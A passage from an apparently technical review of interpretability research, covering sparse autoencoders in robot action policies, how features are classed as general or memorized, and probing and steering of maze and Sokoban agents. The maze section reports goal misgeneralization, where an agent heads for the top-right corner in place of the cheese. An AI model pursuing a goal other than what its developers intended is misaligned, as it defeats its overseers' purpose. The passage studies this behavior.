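| GR00T N1.5 (diffusion transformer) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 0.010 | 76.2% |

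The paper measures the collapse of π0.5 against different baselines. The fall from 89.9 to 3.3 percent starts from the policy with no SAE, so it includes the damage that even a per-token SAE does. The fall from 81.3 to 3.3 percent starts from the policy with a per-token SAE, so it isolates the effect of pooling. Both comparisons use the same 1,440 rollouts per condition, with 20 episodes for each combination of 18 expert layers and four suites. The paper also reports a fall from 93.8 to 8.9 percent, again starting from the policy with no SAE, in a separate sweep on the LIBERO-Object suite alone. Per-token SAEs averaged 83.6 percent in that sweep.

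Pooled SAEs still performed poorly with more active features. Grant and colleagues repeated the test at two expert layers of π0.5 with 32 and 128 active features. Summing their counts gives 109 successes in 240 rollouts for the per-token SAEs with 32 features and 205 with 128, compared with 206 for the unedited policy. The pooled SAEs had 3 and 10 successes, respectively.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the right pooling depends on the architecture. They think π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT store the phase of the movement in the differences between slots, while the other three models have nearly the same activations at every slot. This is plausible for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, but the evidence on SmolVLA is weaker. Its code bypasses the usual layer wrapper, so they could only intervene on the feed-forward output, and the rest of the residual stream passed through unchanged at each slot. When Jin and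 colleagues inserted reconstructions in OpenVLA's last layer on one suite, success was 83 percent at the feed-forward output and 67 percent in the residual stream. SmolVLA may tolerate pooling partly because the intervention changed less of the residual stream.

X-VLA is the oddest case because it did far better with the average than with a separate reconstruction for each slot. A per-token SAE makes a different error at each slot, which could cause jumps between consecutive commands, while the pooled SAE gives every slot the same error. That would explain the gain, but the experiment doesn't test it. The Hugging Face page for the released X-VLA SAEs still lists the per-token set as the primary release, and inserting its reconstructions would probably cut the success rate to roughly half of normal.

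The effect of pooling also depends on which part of a model the SAE covers. In the vision-language part of π0.5, mean-pooled SAEs gave zero success at layers 0 to 12 but 60 to 85 percent at layers 14 to 17, compared with 87.5 percent without an SAE. Grant and colleagues suggest that the late layers do better because their activations vary little between positions. Jin and colleagues' explanation for the weak effect of their own late edits may be enough to account for the difference, since few of the expert's layers remain to read a bad late reconstruction, and none reads the last layer's output.

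Even X-VLA needs the instruction's token positions kept separate. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, then added back, position by position, the average change that the true instruction makes to the activations. This restored the right task in 50 of 90 episodes, and in 54 when the activations first passed through a per-token SAE. When they averaged the change over positions, success fell to 14 of 90 without an SAE and to 2 with a mean-pooled one, about the level of a random direction. An earlier summary by Grant and colleagues called per-token processing essential on most architectures. Their table supports that claim for action slots on two of the five architectures. For the instruction, the claim also held on X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the two models on which they ran this SAE test.

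### Writing the reconstruction back

All the numbers in the table come from replacement. The alternative, residual write-back, adds only a correction to the original activation, as Jin and colleagues do when they edit a feature. For a pooled SAE the two methods are

replacement: hₛ′ = ĥ

residual: hₛ′ = hₛ + Δ

where ĥ and Δ are the same for every slot. After replacement, the difference between any two slots is zero. After a residual write-back it is hₛ − hₜ, exactly as before, so the information that pooling discards never leaves the network.

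This is why the collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues switched to mean-pooled SAEs. Success rose from 0 to 73.3 percent on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0 to 82.0 percent on GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3 to 100 percent on X-VLA. They did not run this test on π0.5. The recovery shows that overwriting the slots had caused the damage, but it isn't evidence that a pooled SAE describes the activations well, because the policy was running mostly on its original activations.

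The starting points for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 are also hard to reconcile with the table, where the same kind of pooled SAE, also with replacement, kept success at 80.4 and 82.6 percent. The write-back figures come from a single matched setting per model, while the table averages over many, so the chosen settings may have been unusually bad. Only the OpenVLA-OFT result fits the averages well.

### A loss that makes neighboring moments alike

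The temporal column is for the Temporal SAE, another idea from language models. Neighboring words usually share a topic, so this SAE adds a training term that pulls the feature codes of adjacent tokens together and pushes other pairs apart. Grant and colleagues adapted it by treating tokens in the same slot at consecutive timesteps as neighbors. Smoother codes might have produced features that last through a whole reach or grasp.

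With the extra term, which pushes codes at consecutive timesteps to be similar, success fell below that of the ordinary per-token SAE on all five models. On π0.5, GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, the cosine similarity between consecutive codes reached about 0.997, compared with 0.857 for the ordinary SAE in a diagnostic at one layer. Consecutive timesteps already shared most of their active features, so the term could raise similarity by making the strengths of those features almost equal. This removed information about how far the movement had progressed. Reconstruction quality barely reflected the change, with at least 97 percent of the variance still explained on these three models. On GR00T N1.5, the error fell from 0.010 to 0.008 while success dropped by almost four points.

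For OpenVLA-OFT, by contrast, poor reconstruction is enough to account for the drop from 80.1 to 46.2 percent. The model had much less training data for this SAE, the similarity reached only 0.717, and the reconstruction error was 0.342. Grant and colleagues also tried only one weight for the extra term, the published default, so a smaller weight might do less harm.

### High variance explained, no success

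The table gives a reason to distrust reconstruction error as a measure of quality. On four of the models, success fell more where per-token error was larger, from 0.1 points on SmolVLA to 15.3 on OpenVLA-OFT. But X-VLA had the second-smallest error and lost 44.6 points.

Jin and colleagues found a sharper contrast between OpenVLA and π0.5. They inserted the reconstruction at one layer at a time, without changing any feature, and ran ten rollouts per task. The figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

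| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success without SAE | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, four layers | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

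With an SAE at layer 17 of π0.5's expert, which explained 95.9 percent of the variance, success stayed at 97.2 percent. An SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA explained 99.9 percent, but every rollout failed. Variance explained weights errors in all directions equally, so a small error can be harmless or cause the rollout to fail, depending on whether it is in a direction that affects the action.

SAEs also lose information that helps predict whether a rollout will succeed. Jin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell successful OpenVLA rollouts from failed ones, using activations averaged over the rollout. On LIBERO-Spatial, its balanced accuracy was 0.976 with the raw activations and 0.794 with the SAE's features, where guessing gives 0.5. On LIBERO-Object, the SAE's features did nearly as well as the raw activations, at 0.926 compared with 0.942.

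π0.5 did better in these tests than in Grant and colleagues' version, where per-token SAEs cost it 8.6 points. Jin and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each suite, so each one had only ten tasks to cover. Grant and colleagues' count of 72 SAEs for π0.5 leaves room for only one per layer, part of the model and pooling method, which is a harder job. How much success survives evidently depends on the SAE as well as the policy.

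### Fourteen wrong tokens

OpenVLA is so sensitive partly because of how it chooses actions. For each of the seven numbers in a command, it picks the bin with the highest score, so when two bins score almost the same, a tiny change in the activation can change which one it picks. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the remaining numbers in that command.

At 7 tokens per timestep, a rollout of 200 timesteps takes 1,400 tokens. That length is realistic for LIBERO, where Jin and colleagues show a failed rollout that timed out at 220 steps. If the inserted reconstruction changes 1 percent of the tokens, a rollout will contain about 14 changed tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of a rollout with no changed tokens is 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, less than one in a million. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000 for that chance to reach 50 percent.

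The 1 percent is an illustration, since Jin and colleagues measured success rather than changed tokens. The calculation also treats all errors alike. A shift to the next bin changes a number by less than half a percent of its range, and the arm may well recover, while a wrong gripper token at the wrong moment makes the robot drop the object. A language model that made 14 odd word choices in 1,400 tokens would usually still produce readable text, but a robot has to continue from the state its last mistake left it in.

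The failures that Jin and colleagues observed were more abrupt than a slow build-up of errors. OpenVLA's commands typically shrank to almost zero and stayed there. A near-zero command leaves the arm where it is, so the next camera image is almost identical to the last one. Unlike a language model's input, which grows with every token it writes, the policy's input then stays almost the same. The SAE makes almost the same error, and the policy chooses the same near-zero command again. One bad choice in the wrong position can therefore end a rollout, whatever the average error rate.

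π0.5 escapes most of this because its output is continuous. A small error in the activations shifts the commands slightly instead of flipping a choice. Each query also produces a whole chunk, and on Jin and colleagues' real arm a 300-step rollout needed only six queries.

Grant and colleagues also found that SAEs on the original OpenVLA explained 87 to 96 percent of the variance, yet inserting them gave zero success at every layer except the last. On OpenVLA-OFT, whose outputs are continuous, they report 99.2 percent success with an SAE inserted, though the average over all its layers and suites, 80.1 percent, is a fairer summary. They conclude that the form of the action decides whether SAEs are usable. The comparison supports this, although OpenVLA-OFT also produces all its action values in parallel, so an error in one can't carry over to later ones.

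Research on the tokenizers that turn movements into tokens has found a similar limit. *ActionPiece* (2026) compared tokenizers by how accurately they reproduce a movement and by how well they keep similar movements close together. Both measures rose with policy success, with a rank correlation of 0.544 for accuracy and 0.681 for keeping similar movements close. The gap is modest, but it fits the idea that the kind of error matters as well as its size. The same idea is the reason for weighting an SAE's reconstruction error by its effect on the action.

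Jin and colleagues responded by choosing OpenVLA's layer 31, where the reconstruction did the least damage. Even there, their feature edits rely on the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. At layer 16 this error is a tenth of a percent of the variance, and OpenVLA can't complete a task without it. Listing the SAE's features or editing one of them doesn't show what the error contains.

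## General features and memorized episodes

An SAE can reconstruct a policy's activations well and contain features that only apply to the episodes it was trained on. A feature that is active whenever the robot grasps something could help a researcher understand the robot in a new kitchen, unlike one that is active only in a single demonstration with a particular mug. Swann and colleagues tried to count both kinds in π0.5 and OpenVLA, and concluded that the large majority of features are records of particular demonstrations.

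### How the features were sorted

Swann and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both parts of π0.5 (the PaliGemma vision-language model and the action expert) and on five layers of OpenVLA. They collected activations by running the policies over recorded demonstrations, so they needed no simulator at this stage, whereas Jin and colleagues recorded activations during rollouts. They used 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks, 2,000 DROID episodes covering 1,545 tasks and, for OpenVLA, 428 episodes from the LIBERO-Goal suite. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations at each timestep over all token positions, so each feature has one strength per timestep.

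A feature counts as interpretable if its activity consistently lines up with an event or visual state that a person can identify. A general feature responds to the same kind of event across diverse episodes, while a memorized feature responds to a specific episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. Memorized features can still be easy to interpret.

Four statistics separate the two kinds. Let zₜ be the feature's activation at timestep t of an episode with T timesteps, and call an episode active if the feature fires in it at least once. A switch sₜ turns on when zₜ rises above 0.1 and turns off only when zₜ falls to zero, so small fluctuations don't count as new events. The statistics are:

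- episode coverage c, the share of all episodes that are active;
- onset count o, the number of times the switch turns on, Σ max(0, sₜ − sₜ₋₁), averaged over active episodes;
- activation magnitude a, the highest zₜ in an episode, averaged over active episodes;
- relative run length ℓ, the average length of one continuous activation as a share of the episode, Σ sₜ / (o × T), with o counted in that episode, averaged over active episodes.

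In an episode of 160 timesteps, a feature that is on for 10 timesteps at the grasp and 10 at the release has two onsets and a run length of 20 / (2 × 160), or about 0.06. A feature that encodes the look of the kitchen and stays on throughout has one onset and a run length of 1.

To label features by hand, Swann and colleagues compared heat maps of the activations with the camera images, then looked at the episodes in which each feature was strongest. They left out ambiguous cases. For each dataset they fitted a logistic regression to 15 general and 15 memorized features from a single layer:

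P(general) = σ(β₀ + β₁o + β₂c + β₃a + β₄ℓ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The fitted weights were:

| Data | Constant | Onset count | Coverage | Magnitude | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | −4.20 | 1.89 | 1.80 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| DROID | −1.78 | 0.74 | 2.36 | 0.35 | −1.04 |

With the LIBERO weights, and ignoring the small magnitude term, the grasp-and-release feature above has a 0.80 probability of being general if it appears in every episode. The kitchen feature has a probability of 0.07 if it appears in 5 percent of episodes. Swann and colleagues tested the classifier by leaving out one labeled feature at a time and predicting its label from the rest. The classifier was right for all 30 features on LIBERO and 29 of 30 on DROID. They then applied it to every feature, using the LIBERO version for OpenVLA as well.

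### Most features count as memorized

| Policy and data | Layers | Active features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.43% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | PaliGemma, all four | 7,175 | 188 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.92% |
| π0.5, DROID | PaliGemma, all four | 6,649 | 719 | 89.19% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | Layer 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.55% |
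| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | All five | 9,389 | 42 | 99.55% |

Swann and colleagues drew 20 random features from each of six SAEs and could interpret 95 of the 120. For the SAE at PaliGemma layer 5 on LIBERO, they could interpret 18 of 20. Fewer than 2 percent of that SAE's features are general, so the sample probably included none of them. The high rate of interpretable features therefore applies mostly to memorized ones.

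The percentages count features in the dictionary, not how much the policy uses each one. A single grasp feature can be used in every episode, but covering many scenes takes many scene features. At layer 5 the SAE uses at most 100 features per timestep, so the 32 general features could be nearly a third of those active at once. A policy could therefore rely on general features all the time even with 98 percent of its dictionary classed as memorized.

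### Hovering over the bowl

Four features from PaliGemma layer 5 on LIBERO fire in over 99 percent of episodes, whatever the scene or object. F128 is active when the robot's hand is above the target object before a grasp, and it grows stronger as the object moves to the center of the wrist camera's image. F1129 fires at each grasp and each placement, so it fires four times in a task with two objects. F1902 is active while the arm carries the object and rises roughly linearly toward the goal. F445 fires near the goal, mostly for the last object, which suggests it tracks completion of the whole task. The classifier gives the first three a probability of about 0.9 and F445 only 0.58.

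DROID has similar features. F158 fires when the robot moves from one part of a task to the next. It fires 16 times in an episode where the robot moves eight bottles. F586 is active during pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and its activation is about half as strong for cans and blocks.

Jin and colleagues point out that matching a feature's activity to video doesn't show that the feature affects the robot. Swann and colleagues tested whether F128 and F1902 have an effect by steering π0.5 in simulation. From the tenth timestep on, they added the feature's decoder direction to the activation at every token position. The robot executed five timesteps of each predicted chunk before the policy predicted the next one.

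The arm was steered with F128 on three tasks: moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, putting a moka pot on a stove, and putting a can of soup in a basket. Each time, it approached the right object but hovered above it instead of picking it up. When steered with F1902, also on three tasks, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. In the soup task, it hit the basket and pushed it away.

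Both results fit the descriptions, but the second is better evidence. The arm passes above the object on every normal attempt, so any edit that stopped the gripper from closing might leave the arm hovering there. A general disturbance seems less likely to send an empty gripper directly to the right destination. Swann and colleagues present the results as trajectories and videos, without success counts or a random feature at the same strength for comparison. In a separate test, steering with random features also moved the hand, so movement alone is weak evidence of a feature's meaning. In that test, steering at PaliGemma layer 17, whose output the action expert never uses, produced no movement.

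Steering with some memorized features pushed the arm in a fixed direction, while steering with others seemed to make it replay a learned movement. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clean activation patterns had little or unpredictable effect on the robot.

### Longer fine-tuning and knowledge insulation

Knowledge insulation is a training method meant to keep fine-tuning on robot data from damaging what a vision-language model learned earlier. It stops the action expert's gradients from updating the vision-language model, which learns by predicting action tokens instead.

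Swann and colleagues compared versions of π0.5 at several points in fine-tuning on DROID. Without insulation, longer training lowered episode coverage and lengthened activations, both signs of memorization. Insulation reversed both trends, but the differences were small. The median P(general) at PaliGemma layer 5 was 0.190 after 10,000 steps, 0.181 after 30,000, 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000, compared with 0.206 for the insulated model. With the DROID weights, appearing in about 7 percentage points more of the episodes would raise a feature's score from 0.181 to 0.206. Swann and colleagues call the shifts subtle and say the measure needs a more rigorous test before it is used to track generalization during training.

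The main result also holds with insulation. The developer of π0.5 had already used it for both π0.5 policies in the table, including the LIBERO policy, in which 98.43 percent of features are memorized.

### What thirty labels can support

The classifier's near-perfect accuracy is partly a result of how its data were labeled and selected. Swann and colleagues labeled a feature general only if statistics such as its coverage and onset count were high, then trained the classifier on those same statistics. They had also removed the ambiguous features, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong. Even without these problems, classifying 15 out of 15 general features correctly would be consistent with an error rate of up to 18 percent on such features.

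With the LIBERO weights, the classifier also labels a general feature as memorized if it fires exactly once per episode, unless its magnitude is near 1. The onset count contributes 1.89 and full coverage adds only 1.80, which together don't cancel the constant of −4.20, so the probability stays below one half. For example, F1939 fires in 73 percent of LIBERO episodes, always in the first 20 timesteps, and seems to represent the arm's starting position. Swann and colleagues consider it general, but their classifier labels it memorized. Its average peak is only 0.037, well below the onset threshold of 0.1, so the software must apply the threshold differently from the published formula.

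The opposite error is also possible, because a feature that fires in only one LIBERO episode still gets a probability of about 0.8 if it switches on three times.

On DROID, the classifier can mislabel features for rare concepts as memorized. F1381 responds to the robot grasping a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It fires in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid, and in 336 others, many of which involve opening a pot. But its coverage is only 0.226, and the classifier labels it memorized.

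*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes an even clearer case, a feature that is active when π0.5 recovers from a failed grasp. It picks out such moments in only 6.5 percent of DROID's episodes. With that coverage and one onset per episode, the DROID formula would give it a probability below 0.3 of being general. Yet when the researchers excluded those moments from fine-tuning, the new policy took much longer to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp. The feature represents a reusable skill that the policy learned from thousands of episodes. The study used a larger corpus, with about 52 million unpooled activations per model and layer, but it did not classify its features as general or memorized, so its results don't directly test the 98 percent figure.

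Swann and colleagues also conclude that larger and more diverse training data produce more general features, because the share of general features rises from OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal to π0.5 on LIBERO to π0.5 on DROID. But the policy also changes in the first step, and the classifier's weights change in the second. A feature that fires once in 60 percent of episodes and stays on for a tenth of each gets a 0.57 probability of being general with the DROID weights and 0.22 with the LIBERO weights, so some of the increase on DROID may come from the change in weights.

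### The policy's memory or the SAE's data

"Memorized" suggests that the policy stored a demonstration in its weights, but the four statistics only measure how a feature behaves across the episodes in the SAE's data. A network that had never trained on those episodes could produce the same pattern. If the network represents blue tiles, and only one scene has blue tiles, the SAE may learn a feature that stays active throughout that scene and nowhere else. The LIBERO demonstrations contain only about 20 visual environments. For DROID, Swann and colleagues used fewer than 3 percent of the policy's roughly 75,000 training episodes, so a feature that looks specific to one episode might recur in many of the others. F322, their own example, responds most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in one office, but it also responds more weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

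The paper says the OpenVLA checkpoint was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, but it also calls LIBERO-Goal, the source of the activations, the model's fine-tuning distribution. One of these statements may be a mistake. If the checkpoint was fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, then 99.55 percent of its features had supposedly memorized demonstrations it was not fine-tuned on.

Mean pooling probably pushes the count in the same direction. Swann and colleagues argue that the timestep is the natural unit for robot data, and storing every token for their DROID sample would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for a single layer. But they averaged over 768 image patches and about 21 text positions, so the average mostly describes the scene, which changes slowly within an episode and a lot between episodes. This favors features with long activations and low coverage.

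SAEs trained with the text tokens kept separate, but with each camera image still averaged into one vector, were harder to interpret. They had fewer than ten clearly general features per layer, and these were often most active on words such as "the" and "and". Separating the text therefore did not reveal many general features, but this test gives little evidence about whether separating the image patches would.

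The small dictionary, with as many features as dimensions, probably lowered the memorized share. A larger dictionary would have room to split a general feature into more specific ones, which could raise the share without any change to the policy.

A better test would apply the same pipeline to π0.5 before fine-tuning, or to episodes held out of training. The paper's closest comparison is an SAE trained on an image encoder that had not been trained on robot data. Its features were denser and did not align with events, but the researchers compared only the 15 most active features in one episode and did not classify them.

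Other evidence suggests that policies memorize. Grant and colleagues noted that success on LIBERO collapses when the objects are moved slightly. But Jin and colleagues found that suppressing a feature chosen on one LIBERO task hurt performance about as much on a different task, so at least some of the features that matter most to the policy are shared across tasks. The share of memorized features in a dictionary is not enough to tell how much the policy depends on them.

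### A second count

Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) come closest to a replication in *Beyond Task Success*. They reused the four statistics, added three that measure how well a feature predicts later states and actions, and divided general features into reactive ones, which respond to the present, and predictive ones. Their classifier was trained on 222 hand-labeled features from LIBERO and was 90.5 percent accurate in cross-validation. They used another 96 labels for RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The table shows the share of memorized features in the vision and action parts of three VLAs. Hardly any of the remaining features were predictive.

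| Policy and benchmark | Vision features memorized | Action features memorized |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 67.4% | 52.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 64.1% | 44.4% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO | 99.4% | 36.5% |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 95.5% | 19.6% |

Mai and colleagues also found that most vision features are memorized, but they put the share at 64.1 percent, not 98 percent, for the vision part of π0.5 on LIBERO. They used activations from the last or nearly last layer, a larger dictionary and their own labels, any of which could account for the difference. Their shares for action features are much lower, though the one for π0.5 on LIBERO is based on only 242 active features. They call their labels weak annotations and their evidence associative. They also describe the features of π0 and π0.5 as mainly reactive, which their own figures for vision contradict.

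Stalled robots may explain the jump to 95.5 percent on RoboTwin. π0.5 completed only 44.3 percent of its rollouts there, and in another 53.0 percent it failed while barely moving. When the arm stands still, the camera image hardly changes, so a vision feature can stay on for the entire episode. The longer a feature stays on, the more likely Mai and colleagues' classifier is to label it "memorized" rather than "reactive", so stalling could raise the memorized count without any memorization.

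## Probing and steering game agents trained without language

Every robot policy discussed so far builds on a vision-language model, so the concept directions inside it could be left over from pretraining on text and images. Researchers can check this in game-playing agents, which learn from reward without any text. If they can still find a direction for "the goal is here" or "this box will go left", then the linear representation hypothesis doesn't depend on language.

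### The maze and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that another group had trained to find cheese in random mazes. The network takes a small image of the maze and picks one of four moves or stands still. In the training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a network competently does something other than what its developers intended.

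The agent's choice between cheese and corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A logistic regression on three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy.

They then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly mirrors the maze. By looking at plots, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move at the split changed. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 percent of cases when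 the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also have some influence on the move that position doesn't explain.

Setting a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored this by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. These per-step scores overstate the control somewhat, since at 0.647 per step the agent would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1 percent of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

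Their other method is the steering described earlier, with a vector computed from one pair of inputs. For the "cheese vector" they ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent at the start, with and without the cheese, and subtracted:

v = h(maze, cheese) − h(maze, no cheese)

They then added αv to the layer at every step. With α = −1, the probability of moving toward the cheese fell substantially across 100 test mazes, but with α = +1 it did not change. The "top-right vector" comes from comparing the original maze with a version altered so that the agent can reach a point higher up in the top-right. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. (The printed formula subtracts the altered maze from the original, which would point the vector away from the corner, so the order may be a mistake.) Adding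 the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects.

Each vector worked only when added or only when subtracted, although a linear representation would predict opposite effects from the two. Mini and colleagues saw no appreciable difference with other values of α. One possible explanation is that the activations already contain the cheese signal, so adding it again has no effect, while subtracting it hides the cheese. This fits their finding that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as there being no cheese at that spot. The vector covers all 32,768 activations, so it also includes the cheese's location. This makes it closer to a representation of cheese in one place than to a general concept of cheese, although a vector from one maze could work in another.

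### Probing a Sokoban agent square by square

The maze network only has to represent where something is. Researchers have used Sokoban to test whether an agent also represents what it is going to do. In this puzzle the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 area with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agents are Deep Repeated ConvLSTM networks (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They are model-free, meaning they have no built-in simulator for trying out moves. The most studied version has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board. Filters covering 3 by 3 squares update the memory at each square from the squares around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move, in passes called ticks, and its memory carries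 over to the next move. It has about 1.3 million parameters.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed the memory for two concepts, both defined for each square:

- agent approach direction, the side from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- box push direction, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

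Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. A program can compute the labels from the agent's later moves once the episode is over.

The smaller probe computes a score for each of the five values from the 32 numbers at one square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The larger probe also uses the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained both on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with different levels. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each value and averages the results over the five.

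As a baseline, the same probes were trained on the raw observation, which has seven numbers per square. The probes on the memory scored far higher than the baseline in all three layers. Adding the surrounding squares helped the baseline a lot but barely helped the probes on the memory, which means the network stores its information about a square at that square. The baseline shows that the probe isn't working out the moves by itself, but it is easy to beat because a linear formula on one or nine squares can't follow a route across the board. A network trained on the whole board to predict the agent's moves would be a harder test.

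Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did similar work at the same time on a DRC agent they trained for 2 billion steps. Their probes took 192 numbers per square as input, covering all three layers. They tested the probes on hard levels, where the box-direction probe had an F1 score of 86.4 percent and correctly predicted over 90 percent of box moves as far as 50 steps ahead. A similar probe on a plain convolutional network with no memory scored 84.5 percent, so this kind of representation is not unique to the DRC design.

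### How the plan forms

The probes can be read at every tick, so researchers can watch the predicted route form. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 score rose over those ticks, meaning the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more closely. In individual levels, the plan grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several parts growing at once. In some levels, the decoded route first ran through an impassable spot, then changed to a longer route that worked.

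The extra ticks also help the agent play. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's success rate rose by 4.7 points when they forced it to take six "thinking steps", in which it gets the same observation again and its moves have no effect. It newly solved 6.87 percent of all levels but failed 2.23 percent that it could solve without these steps. On the newly solved levels, the agent without the extra steps had been pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

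The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching any box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 of these cycles and argued that training encourages them because they give the network more ticks. The box-direction probe's F1 score was lower at the start of a cycle (51 percent) than at comparable moments outside cycles (68 percent), and it improved faster during cycles, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. When the researchers retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for a "do nothing" move, it replaced many of the circling steps with that move. They found no clear linear representation of the cycling behavior. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering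 yes.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses its plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has a weight vector for each value, such as "never" or "down", and they added these vectors to the agent's memory at chosen squares. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random vectors of similar length, and the figures are averages over five probes.

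| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors clearly do better, but the random vectors also succeed surprisingly often. For the agent's route in layer 3, the five random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded in over two-thirds of the levels. Disturbing the short route can evidently be enough to make the agent take the long one. The box result in layer 3 is the clearest evidence that the specific direction matters.

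Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones, and chose the size of the edit case by case. If p is the probe's weight vector for the wanted direction, the edit is

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

This moves the activation just far enough along p for the probe's score to reach α, and changes nothing if the score is already that high. The intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicts with how often an edit along its direction changed the agent's behavior as intended. The last column counts a success if the edit worked for any of the alternative directions, because the network tended not to follow edits toward pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall.

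| Probe | F1 score | Edit works, average | Edit works, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts better than the one for the agent's direction, yet editing along it has even less effect. F1 scores alone are therefore not enough to tell which of these probes could steer the agent. Part of the gap between prediction and steering may come from the edit, which changed only the square where the box, target or agent currently was and left the old plan in memory at other squares.

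Editing the agent's own direction worked in at least 90 percent of Bush and colleagues' levels but in only 7.1 percent of Taufeeque and colleagues' cases, probably because the levels differed. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the agent was walking toward the boxes and had two workable routes. In ordinary play it is often pushing a box, and the box's route then determines where the agent must go. Taufeeque and colleagues also found, in their own toy levels, that editing the agent's direction settled a choice between two equally good paths. When they stopped editing, the network usually computed a better plan and followed it.

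### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan could be read without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the same agent's memory (32 in each of three layers), and many stood for one direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is high at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square. They called 59 of the channels path channels, of which they labeled 20 as box movement, 10 as agent movement and 29 as combinations of these. Another 8 mark targets, boxes or the agent, 8 hold the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

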